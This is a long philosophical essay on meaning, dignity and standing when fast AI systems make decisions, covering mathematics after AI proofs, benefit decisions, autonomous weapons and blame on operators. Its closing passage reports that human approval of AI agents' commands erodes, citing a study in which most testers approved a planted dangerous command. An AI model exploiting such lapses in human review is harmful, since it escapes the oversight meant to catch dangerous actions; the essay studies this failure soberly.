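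A machine can make a telic activity pointless by reaching its end first, but it cannot do this to an atelic activity such as going for a walk, which has no end to reach. Much work is both telic and atelic, so a person may be able to change which aspect of it she values. The doctor at the bedside is trying to diagnose one man, which is telic, but she is also practising medicine, which is atelic.

This change of attitude would help her less than it helps someone out for a walk, because practising medicine consists largely of trying to make particular people better. If the system has already treated each patient by the time she decides what to do, it is doubtful that she is still practising medicine rather than just rehearsing it. Atelic activities are safe from fast machines only if they do not depend on tasks that a machine can finish first. Singing, walking and talking with friends easily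 meet this condition. Bringing up children mostly meets it, since a parent who no longer has to cook can still eat with the children.

### Choosing the slower way

In a game, people choose a slow method on purpose. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer's quickest way to get the ball in the hole is to carry it there. The rules make her use a club instead, and she accepts them because they make the game possible. Similarly, a marathon runner does not regret taking longer than she would by taxi.

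Chess shows that unbeatable machines need not put people off a game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. His successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to a program on an ordinary computer in 2006, and a phone can now beat any human player. Yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and reported more than 200 million in 2025. These figures include everyone who ever signed up, and the pandemic and a popular television series brought in many of them, so they don't show that unbeatable machines made people keener on chess.

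Chess players preserved their contest by excluding machines from it. At an ordinary tournament, a player who consults a program is cheating, even if she has an hour left on her clock. In correspondence chess, players send each other moves over weeks or months. Its international federation allows programs, and almost all games between its top players now end in draws. The pieces and moves are the same, but the players have much less left to do.

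Machines have also improved human play. Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of their decisions rose after AlphaGo's victories, as players tried more new moves. But Lee Sedol lost his reason for playing and retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player would face an opponent nobody could defeat.

### Relationships

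Other philosophers find much of the meaning of life in friendship, family and love. In "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that a person's reason to love a friend lies partly in the history they share. Somebody just as kind and funny could not simply take the friend's place, because they would not share that history.

A shared history takes time to build. The communication researcher Jeffrey Hall estimated in 2018 that people need about 50 hours together to become casual friends and more than 200 to become close ones. A fast system could introduce two people, find them a free evening and translate for them, but it could not give them years of shared history in a few days.

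Friendship does not require people to be quick, and being slow matters little because friends are usually about as slow as each other. If an automated system has already treated a boy in hospital, his mother can still hold his hand, though she may wish she could have protected him, since love includes wanting to help. Fast systems could, however, weaken friendships. Friends grow close by needing each other, and if everyone asks a machine for advice because it answers at once, they will have fewer reasons to call each other.

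### Finding out what counts as success

People may also remain part of serious work because nobody knows what would count as doing it well until they have tried. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, make this argument as part of a theory of why people might keep taking part in work with very capable AI systems. They give three grounds:

- *Technical or complementarity:* people contribute something the system lacks. For example, a system might propose recipes that people have to taste. This ground weakens as AI improves, unless some useful difference remains.
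- *Normative or developmental:* taking part is valuable in itself or for what it does for people. A physician may need to review a treatment she will answer for, and a student learns by working through a proof. This ground lasts as long as people value taking part.
- *Emergence:* the standard of success takes shape only as people work on the task. Fourati and colleagues think this ground would last even if AI were extremely capable and nobody valued taking part for its own sake.

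They call the standard a "target", and its gradual formation "target emergence". In their example, someone asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture changes the picture but not the target. After looking at several versions, she realises she wants a warm neighbourhood café instead, and judges every picture by a different standard.

Fourati and colleagues distinguish three strengths of target emergence. A target is *revealed* if the person had it all along but could not put it into words. It is *refined* if a vague aim becomes specific, and *constituted* if the work creates or replaces the standard itself. They write the general process as

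$$G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$$

where $G_{t+1}$ is the target after the next round, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is everything that has happened so far, including drafts and reactions to them, and $\Phi_G$ is the process that turns this history into a new target. The equation is very general, but it makes one definite point. Knowing what the person wanted at the start may not be enough to work out what she will want at the end.

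Suppose the dispatcher began her October list wanting to cut off as few households as possible. The system replayed last winter's failures under her first draft, and she saw one small district lose power four times. She then decided that districts should take turns, even if more households lost power in total. The system could run each replay in a second, but it had to wait for her reaction because she had no view about taking turns until she saw the results.

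This does not help her on the night of the failure, when the target has already been set by the list. It also does not help the late doctor, because everybody knew before she arrived that the patient should survive. Target emergence gives people a lasting role in choosing what to aim for, and they can take as long as they need for most of that work.

### A system that knows her verdict first

But if the system could correctly predict on October 1 which list the dispatcher would sign on October 31, it could install that list at once and save her a month of drafting.

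Fourati and colleagues reply first that such a prediction would be extremely difficult, because small errors build up from one round to the next. If the system predicted each round correctly 95% of the time, it would have a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of predicting all twenty rounds correctly. But the system does not have to predict every step if many different routes lead to the same list.

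They also point out that some people never settle on a target, so there may be no final choice to predict. Even when there is one, a person may reject it if they see it too early. The user who asked for a modern coffee shop might turn down a picture of the café she would eventually have chosen, because she has not yet made the comparisons that would have led her to choose it.

The system could try to win the dispatcher over with an explanation. Fourati and colleagues answer that if the explanation changes what she counts as success, it does what the drafts would have done, so she still helps form the target, in one short exchange. This concedes a good deal, because a month of her work could shrink to ten minutes of listening. An explanation good enough to win her over to this list might also have won her over to another. They recognise the danger and warn of "target collapse", in which a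 system narrows people's aims too early to the few options it shows them. The system has to choose which drafts she sees, because it can write a thousand while she reads one.

Finally, the system might install the predicted list without asking her. If she would have ended up with this list whichever drafts she saw, the city gets the same rules without her agreement. That is a loss only if her agreement matters in itself, which is the normative ground again. The emergence ground adds something when different drafts would have led her to different lists, any of which she would have accepted. In that case there is no single verdict to predict, and by installing one of the lists the system makes the choice for her.

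### What learning is for

If a system can do all the work students are training to do, it is less obvious why they should learn to do it. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI system that carries out any task perfectly once someone has set the goal. Some tasks and skills would become obsolete, just as most people no longer grind grain or calculate with logarithm tables. But a student who writes an essay may also be learning what counts as evidence and when to doubt a conclusion, and she doesn't learn this by receiving a finished essay.

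Yao thinks learning should preserve five capacities: setting ends, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising an arrangement, and taking part in shared practices. The risk is "capacity dissolution", in which essays, reports and decisions continue to appear while people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. This loss is hard to notice because the essays may be getting better.

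The argument gives people a reason to learn slowly what a machine can do at once. However, it partly assumes its conclusion, because Yao stipulates that the perfect system has no authority to choose goals, so people still need to know how to choose them. Also, most of the five capacities matter because they keep institutions answerable, so learning them is still a means to an end. Only participation comes close to being worthwhile in itself, as when people learn to listen and object by making music together.

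### Mathematics

Mathematicians now have to decide whether they value the activity or its results. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents worked for 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

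*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, including Tao. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories warn that producing answers ever faster could destroy this process, which takes time and depends on people talking to one another.

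Tao had explained the mechanism in August 2026, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He observes that progress on one aim of mathematics, such as solving problems, building theories or training students, used to bring progress on the others. Machines that only produce solutions break this link. He divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI greatly speeds up the first two, but the fourth is "slow and human", and the fifth is slower still. Without changes, he expects "proof indigestion", in which results pile up faster than people can absorb them.

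The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes what someone can gain from a problem without solving it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He began with cubes and wrote down the differences between neighbouring ones, then the differences between those:

$$1, 8, 27, 64, 125 \;\to\; 7, 19, 37, 61 \;\to\; 12, 18, 24 \;\to\; 6, 6$$

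He found that the cubes always end in sixes, and that $n$th powers always end in $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. He did not prove the theorem, and it hardly mattered that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. When he met the topic in lessons, he understood it much better because he had played with it.

Yet Gowers declined to sign the declaration. He thinks mathematicians fall on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he does not want to call the second group's attitude wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, seems to belong to the second group. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. In Setiya's terms, Tsimerman's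 aim is telic, and a faster machine can keep him from achieving it. The declaration gives such people a reason to change what they value, but they may be unable or unwilling to do so.

Some mathematicians are more hopeful. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that concepts matter more than proofs. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations, and Évariste Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman's own work on black hole stability produced a proof of well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows why the result is true. He would be glad to have AI prove more theorems while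 he looks for concepts and new questions. His colleague Gregory Conti fears that people will lose their reasons to strive, but Klainerman answers that each solved problem can reveal questions nobody could ask before.

Much of this hope depends on AI remaining poor at inventing concepts. This is a technical ground in Fourati and colleagues' sense, so it is the kind most likely to disappear. Tsimerman predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. If he is right, Klainerman may lose the part of the work he has reserved for people. He could still want to understand why black holes are stable, and a machine could explain the answer but could not understand it for him.

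A change in what mathematicians value would also need support from their institutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them.

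STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to ask authors directly to show that they understand their work. It listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference introduced new rules because AI tools have made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also requires an author to appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the paper's main ideas, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

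The committee wants a manageable number of papers and speakers who can answer questions, and does not discuss meaning in life. Still, the video makes understanding count, which a finished proof alone does not do. It protects less of the activity than the declaration's signatories might like, because an author can learn to explain a proof that a machine found and so understand the result without having searched for it.

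One of the signatories, Hugo Duminil-Copin, thinks the search matters. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports his remark that dropping someone on the summit of Everest from the air is very different from climbing it. But climbing Everest when an aircraft could take you there fits Suits's definition of a game, and mathematicians may object to the implication that their life's work has become one.

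### Whether this makes serious work a hobby

Someone can climb a mountain for pleasure even if a helicopter would get there faster, but a rescuer has to take the helicopter when an injured walker is freezing near the top. Medicine is like the rescue. If a doctor chose to diagnose patients more slowly than an AI system could because she found the work absorbing, her patients would die. She can still diagnose imaginary patients in the evenings, but she became a doctor to cure people, so telling her that diagnosis is enjoyable in itself does not answer her complaint.

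Suits recognized the difficulty at the end of *The Grasshopper*, where he imagines a Utopia in which machines supply everything and some inhabitants still build houses or do science because they enjoy it. Eventually they conclude that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They start persuading themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and that scientists need to solve old problems again.

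Chess players need only a board and an opponent, but mathematicians need years of training that someone has to pay for, and societies pay more readily for cures and bridges than for other people's pastimes. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) warns that mathematics will become less important if other disciplines turn to AI for the guidance they now seek from it. The Hinternet's *Generative Humanity* is more optimistic and notes that "school" and "scholarship" come from a Greek word for leisure. But it also doubts whether any political and economic system in the near future would tolerate so much free inquiry.

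The best reply starts from the purpose of cures. Setiya distinguishes activities that are good because they remove something bad, which he calls *ameliorative*, from those that make life positively worth living, which he calls *existential*. His example is John Stuart Mill, who as a young man realised that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and fell into a long depression. If the only worthwhile activities were ones that relieve suffering, a world without suffering would contain nothing worth doing, and it would be hard to explain why we should want such a world.

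The doctor treats her patients so that they can go back to their friends, their choirs and perhaps their mathematics. These activities give her work much of its purpose, so they can hardly be trivial. Calling them hobbies may make them sound minor only because most people have had to fit them into the hours left over from work.

This reply shows that a life can be meaningful even if nobody urgently needs what the person does. It gives a young person good reason to expect that she will still find things worth devoting herself to. It is less reassuring for the doctor, who has given thirty years to medicine. She may accept everything Setiya says about choirs and still be sorry that her patients recover without her.

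## What dignity requires for people whom fast systems decide about

A tenant applies for housing benefit a week before his rent is due. The council's system compares his wages with the limit and refuses him in forty milliseconds because he earns slightly too much. The refusal is correct, and an official who spent an hour on his file would have made the same decision. But nobody at the council has thought about him, and he may feel insulted as well as disappointed. Whether he has a real complaint depends on what dignity is and what it requires of other people.

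### Worth that has no price

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished dignity from price. If a thing has a price, something of equal value can replace it. Nothing can replace a person in this way, so a person has dignity. Kant thought people have this worth because they can act on moral principles they recognise for themselves. He concluded that we must never treat anyone merely as a means to our own ends.

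The tenant keeps this worth whatever the system does, but Kant's example of a false promise helps show when the people who run it fail to respect him. A man who borrows money he secretly intends not to repay is using the lender, who could not possibly agree to this. The tenant could agree to an income limit that applies to everyone, and to software that checks it quickly. But if the system refused every doubtful claim because the council knew that few people appeal, the council would be saving money by using the people who don't appeal, and the tenant could not agree to that.

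Kant's view also affects how the council should treat mistakes. Any large office makes some, whether it uses software or clerks, so Kant can hardly forbid them all. But a manager who cites a low error rate and leaves a wrongly refused tenant without his money treats him as replaceable, as if other people's correct payments made up for the one he was denied.

### The religious account

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved, instead holds that people have dignity because God created them in his image. On this view, dignity doesn't depend on skill or success, and it remains intact in people who cannot use their abilities, such as someone who is unconscious.

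The Vatican, quoting Francis, urges caution about letting algorithms judge people by their past behaviour, because people can change and such judgments may leave no room for mercy. An official might notice that the tenant is about to lose his overtime and tell him to apply again in a fortnight. A system with no rule for this would miss it however slowly it ran, so the objection concerns what the system leaves out much more than its speed.

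The note is stricter about medicine, where decisions about treatment "must always remain with the human person". Read literally, this would have barred the hospital system from giving adrenaline to the man with falling blood pressure before his doctor had made a diagnosis. But the note also holds people responsible for the power they delegate to AI, so on a milder reading, the doctors who adopted the hospital's rule for allergic reactions could count as having made the decision. The note does not discuss such emergencies, and only the milder reading seems acceptable when a minute's delay could kill.

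Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter of high authority) released on May 25, 2026. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warned that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. The tenant might say the council knew him only as a wage figure.

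Smuha (2022), in *The human condition in an algorithmized world*, raises a similar worry, drawing on twentieth-century Jewish thinkers including Emmanuel Levinas and Hannah Arendt. She starts from the fact that people always live in relation to one another, and fears that widespread use of AI will weaken the responsibilities this involves. For Levinas, responsibility begins when one person faces another, but nobody at the council ever faces the tenant. That seems a serious loss if he is about to become homeless, though it matters less if he only wanted a parking permit.

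### Dignity as high rank

Jeremy Waldron argues in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) that modern societies kept the older idea of dignity as high rank and extended it to everyone, like a caste society with a single, very high caste.

Waldron finds in ordinary legal procedure the same respect once shown to a duke, whose claim nobody would have dismissed without hearing him. When a court applies a rule to someone, it lets her give her side of the story and argue about what the rule means. Officials don't owe such a hearing to a dangerous dog or a derelict house when they decide what to do about it.

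On this account, dignity requires a hearing, which can follow a fast decision. The council may refuse the tenant in forty milliseconds if, before his rent is due, he can put his case to someone with the power to change the result. He has high rank in name only if the hearing comes after his eviction or the official can only read him the decision from a screen.

If rank depends on law, it is less secure than Kantian worth. A legislature that abolished hearings might then take away part of people's dignity. Kant would reply that people still had all their dignity and that the legislature was failing to respect it. The difference is small for the tenant, since both views condemn abolishing the hearings.

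### How a correct decision could wrong someone

In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), Stephen Darwall distinguished *appraisal respect* from *recognition respect*. Appraisal respect is admiration for how well someone does something. Recognition respect is giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. A judge who doesn't admire a burglar at all may still owe him a fair trial.

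Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), uses recognition respect to argue that an AI system can wrong people even when it decides correctly. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People who face life-changing decisions are entitled to recognition respect, especially from those with a duty of care towards them, such as their doctor or judge.
2. This requires somebody to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the decision for this particular person while understanding what it will do to her life.
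3. Only a moral agent can do this. AI systems can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability.
4. A doctor or judge who merely passes on a system's conclusion does not bear the weight either.
5. So when a system decides, nobody bears the weight, and the person goes without the respect she is owed, even if every expert would have reached the same conclusion.

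This is not a responsibility gap, because Susienka's complaint remains when nothing has gone wrong and there is nobody to blame.

The second step is the easiest to doubt. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of people may feel very little when she sentences the next one, and it would be odd if each defendant's dignity depended on her mood. Susienka does think we should worry about a judge who feels nothing when making such decisions. But the argument works better if bearing the weight means paying attention to the case, standing by the decision and being ready to explain it to the person. A human reviewer with 1.8 seconds per case cannot do that, and neither can a machine.

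Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them. She overstates this when she writes that we learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A patient who learns that nine in ten people recover from her illness has learned something useful, and human doctors rely on such figures too. But a good doctor also asks whether this patient differs from the others in some way that matters, and needs time to find out.

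### When nobody has time to bear the weight

Susienka sets aside autonomous weapons and vehicles, partly because events often move too fast for the people on the spot to take back control. The judges and doctors she has in mind have more time. But doctors also face emergencies, and nobody endorsed the adrenaline for the man with falling blood pressure until it was already working. If we apply her second step strictly, the hospital failed to respect him, even though he would probably be glad that it didn't wait for someone to endorse the treatment.

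Perhaps the doctors who wrote the hospital's rule bore the weight of the decision in advance, since they knew the system would apply it to frightened people who might die if the rule was wrong. But they did not know this man, and Susienka wants a judgment about a particular person. An hour later, his own doctor can supply some of what is missing by reading what the system did, deciding whether she stands by it, and sitting down to tell him. Susienka also wants the decision to be communicated by the person who made it, and that part of the duty can wait.

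Her argument therefore applies less strongly to emergencies. She accepts that letting AI decide may sometimes be the best option overall, as long as people are honest about what they lose by it. The staff do not wrong the patient by leaving out something no one could have done in time, though they might wrong him if no one ever explained afterwards. This excuse covers only cases that really are urgent. A parole board could not use it to defend refusing a prisoner in milliseconds when he would not have left prison for another month anyway.

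### A right to a human decision

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) argues that we rightly care about procedures as well as outcomes, though more in some settings than in others. A patient with suspected cancer may care only that her diagnosis is accurate, whether a doctor or a machine makes it. But using a robot judge would sacrifice something important, even if it were less biased than a human one, because the rule of law involves reciprocity among fellow citizens. A human judge lives under the same laws as the defendant and could one day stand trial herself.

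Many legal decisions also have no single best answer. Tasioulas criticises writers who treat bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. A judge may also have to consider how serious the charge is and who will look after the accused person's children. Two good judges could weigh these things differently without either making a mistake.

Tasioulas's remark about cancer seems to conflict with Susienka's view that doctors should bear the weight of their decisions. They conflict less if we separate the diagnosis from the choice of treatment. Whether a tumour is malignant is a question of fact, but whether an 80-year-old should have it removed depends partly on how she wants to spend the years she has left. Giving adrenaline is more like the diagnosis, because almost every patient would want it. That makes it a good case for a fast system, unlike turning off a ventilator.

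Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. She cites Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as supporters. But in his 2020 article "A Right to a Human Decision", Huq is sceptical of such a right and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. European data protection law already contains a limited version of the right to a human decision. With some exceptions, it protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

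Huq's scepticism is reasonable, since human decisions can be slower and more biased. Susienka grants that someone who has faced prejudice all her life might prefer an AI judge, and does not want to deny her one. She also notes that some governments turned to AI to avoid delay.

Suppose the council receives 1,000 claims. If officials decided every claim, they would wrongly deny money to 60 people, while the system would wrongly deny it to 30. The council could let the system decide and give everyone it refuses the right to have an official review the decision. If all 30 ask for a review and officials correct four-fifths of the mistakes they review, six people remain wrongly refused. If only half ask, 18 remain. The right to an official's judgment does more good when it applies after the system decides, provided that people know they have it and officials don't simply accept the system's decision.

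### Weapons

Unlike the patient, who would have wanted the adrenaline, and the tenant, who can appeal, a person killed by an autonomous weapon would not have wanted the outcome and cannot contest it. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked whether such weapons would be wrong even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. He described the belief that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He compared this to legal systems' reluctance to try people in their absence. According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, he said that taking any human life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation".

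Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question of whether machines can choose targets as well as people do from the question of whether machines should have the power of life and death at all. On the first, he thinks it unfair to demand perfection, since soldiers make many mistakes. On the second, he rejects fully autonomous weapons even if they turn out to be better at targeting, but accepts weapons over which people keep meaningful control.

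Human Rights Watch (2025) extends the concern to policing, where officers should try non-violent means before using force, and where fear of autonomous weapons could keep people from protesting. In another statement, Human Rights Watch objects that machines, because they are not alive, would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a human life. Bullets can't understand or respect it either, so the objection has to be that the machine takes over a decision that a person should have made.

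People have often killed without thinking about each victim. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference without knowing who is there, and a soldier taken by surprise may shoot by reflex. Heyns allows for this in his report, where he complains that machines rule out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". His argument is therefore strongest where a person could have stopped to think, and it gives little reason to object to a machine that replaces a reflex.

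A harder objection is that human decisions could kill more civilians. Suppose officers choosing targets would kill 50 civilians by mistake, and an autonomous system would kill 20. Insisting on human deliberation would then mean 30 more deaths, and those 30 people have as much dignity as anyone the weapons are aimed at. Heyns acknowledges the case against his own position. He calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and notes that machines do not act out of fear, fatigue or revenge. A soldier who meets a stranger may shoot at once to save his own life, whereas a robot could move closer and hold its fire until somebody shot at it.

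Heyns replies that soldiers can also show compassion beyond what the rules require. This answers only part of the objection. If soldiers spare civilians out of compassion, the figure of 50 already reflects it. The figure would not reflect compassion towards enemy fighters, whom a soldier may lawfully kill but sometimes spares. Losing that compassion would be a real loss, but it is hard to tell the families of the 30 that preserving it was worth their relatives' lives. If the figures were like these and no better arrangement were available, the argument from dignity would not seem strong enough to justify the slower method.

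The case for speed is clearest in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act. Heyns's argument concerns force against human beings, so it does not forbid a system from shooting down a missile. But it can be hard to tell whether a target has people in it. In 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

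Having a person approve each attack does not guarantee deliberation either. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the report, the officers mostly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine targets independently.

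If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each attack, but hardly anyone deliberated. Twenty seconds is less time than the dispatcher needs to read and understand one alert. About ten of every hundred people marked would be there by mistake, and checking their sex would save only the women among them. The report says the military often attacked these men at home, so nothing about the targets required such haste, and someone could have spent an hour reviewing each one.

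### Whether dignity adds anything

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in "Dignity is a useless concept" (2003) that appeals to dignity are either slogans or vague restatements of other ideas, mainly respect for persons and their autonomy. Many of the wrongs that fast systems do support her argument. A wrongly refused tenant loses money he needs, and a secret rule prevents him from planning his life. A man whom officers wrongly approve as a target is killed. We can explain these wrongs in terms of welfare and autonomy, usually more precisely than in terms of dignity.

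Correct decisions are harder for her. Suppose a hospital rightly refuses two patients an operation that would probably kill them. A surgeon reads the first patient's notes, thinks about what the refusal will mean for her, and tells her in person. The second patient gets an automatic message with the same reasons. Both patients have the same prospects and choices, but the second might complain that nobody thought her life worth ten minutes of a surgeon's time.

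Macklin could say that the message hurt the second patient's feelings, which is a matter of welfare. But a kinder message would then be enough to put things right, even if still nobody had looked at her notes, and that seems inadequate. A better answer for Macklin is that the hospital failed to respect her as a person. This is very close to what Susienka means by denying someone recognition respect, so they would mainly disagree about the word "dignity", and the patient's complaint doesn't depend on that word.

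### Slower people

Hardly anyone believes that a person's worth depends on speed. A small child can spend five minutes putting on a pair of shoes, someone recovering from a stroke may need half a minute to find a word, and most people in their eighties react more slowly than they did at thirty. If worth depended on speed, all of them would have less of it than a quick-witted adult, who would herself lose some whenever she was tired. People don't matter less because machines can do in a second what takes a person half a minute, if worth and speed are indeed unrelated.

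The same problem arises if worth depends on intelligence or reason and speed is only a rough sign of it, because people differ in intelligence too. John Rawls suggested a way to avoid this. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside. In the same way, everyone with at least a minimum capacity for moral thought could have equal worth, however quick or clever they are. On this view, a machine with a much greater capacity would not reduce anyone else's worth.

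This view may exclude some people, such as newborn babies and people with very advanced dementia. Kant's account has the same problem because he bases worth on a capacity for morality. The Vatican's account avoids it, but will persuade only people who share its belief in God. Tasioulas considers the idea, from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, that a person's worth comes from the love of others. He objects that unloved people would then have no worth, and that it is unclear how others could give us worth unless they already had it. He leaves open whether a non-religious explanation can succeed.

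The argument from slower people doesn't depend on a theory of where worth comes from, because we can be surer that a stroke patient has lost none of her worth than we can be of any such theory. Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect and recognition respect helps to explain why speed can seem to matter. Appraisal respect is the admiration we feel for a doctor who makes a quick diagnosis, and we may feel less of it for a slow one. Both doctors are owed the same recognition respect, and so is a patient who takes all morning to describe his symptoms.

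Equal worth does not entitle everyone to make every decision. Parents don't let a toddler drive, and a hospital should not delay a patient's adrenaline so that a slower person can make the decision. But the reason for not waiting has to be the harm delay would cause, not that slower people count for less. When waiting would do little harm, they have a good claim to the time they need. A court lets a witness with a stammer finish his sentence, and many schools give some disabled pupils longer in exams.

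People who design fast systems can easily deny slower people that time without meaning to. The Vatican quotes Francis's complaint that the present economic model does little to help "the slow, the weak, or the less talented" find opportunities in life. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, engineers might time the lights for people who walk 1.2 metres a second. If the road is 12 metres wide, everyone gets ten seconds to cross, but someone who walks 0.8 metres a second needs fifteen and is still in the road when the cars start.

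The dispatcher's utility could make the same mistake. Suppose that before it disconnects a third district, it texts every household and gives anyone who depends on medical equipment two minutes to reply. Most people answer within one minute, but a woman of 85 needs four to find her glasses and type an answer, and she is more likely than most of her neighbours to need the equipment. If the grid can safely hold for five minutes, the utility should give her the extra time. If it can hold for only two, someone should have asked her before the emergency whether she depends on medical equipment.

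## What happens to the standing of people whose decisions no longer count

At the public meeting after the blackout, the households want to know who cut them off. The log shows that the dispatcher was on duty and had a working halt button, so they blame her. Nobody from the company that built the control system is there. The dispatcher has to answer for what happened during that one second, even though she had no influence on it.

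### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the operator nearest to an automated system may be blamed for an accident even though she had limited control over it. Elish named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft in control. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. The stall warning then misled them, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze,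 the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish also criticises the certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes badly, the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

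Elish doesn't claim that operators are innocent. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been looking down. But Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and running it disabled the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

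Operators sometimes escape blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because investigators had already spent months on the accidents before the public heard of them, and because the technicians had no way to tell that anything was wrong.

The halt button makes the dispatcher seem able to prevent a disconnection that nobody could have stopped in time. Without it, the households would look for someone else to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that, in contracts for AI systems, putting a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors, while suppliers disclaim responsibility for the harm.

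Being answerable for what we do is normally part of having standing, which is why we don't hold toddlers to account as we do adults. But the dispatcher has only the burdens of that standing, because people hold her to account for a decision in which her judgement that night played no part.

### Reviewers who stop judging

An employer could make a system wait for a person's approval and still give her too little time to think. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) describes a cycle in which AI produces work faster, so managers raise quotas and shorten time limits for the professionals who check it. The professionals can no longer assess whether a diagnosis or a legal argument is sound, so they fall back on "criteria satisfaction", checking only that it has the features they expect. A lawyer might see that a brief cites cases in the right format without finding out whether the cases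 exist. Because the work now moves smoothly, managers raise the quotas again.

Sarma thinks people can recover their judgement if institutions give them time to use it. The paper's larger thesis is that systems trained to maximise a reward can never truly follow norms. That is much more contentious, but the account of reviewers doesn't depend on it.

Recent experiments give it some support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

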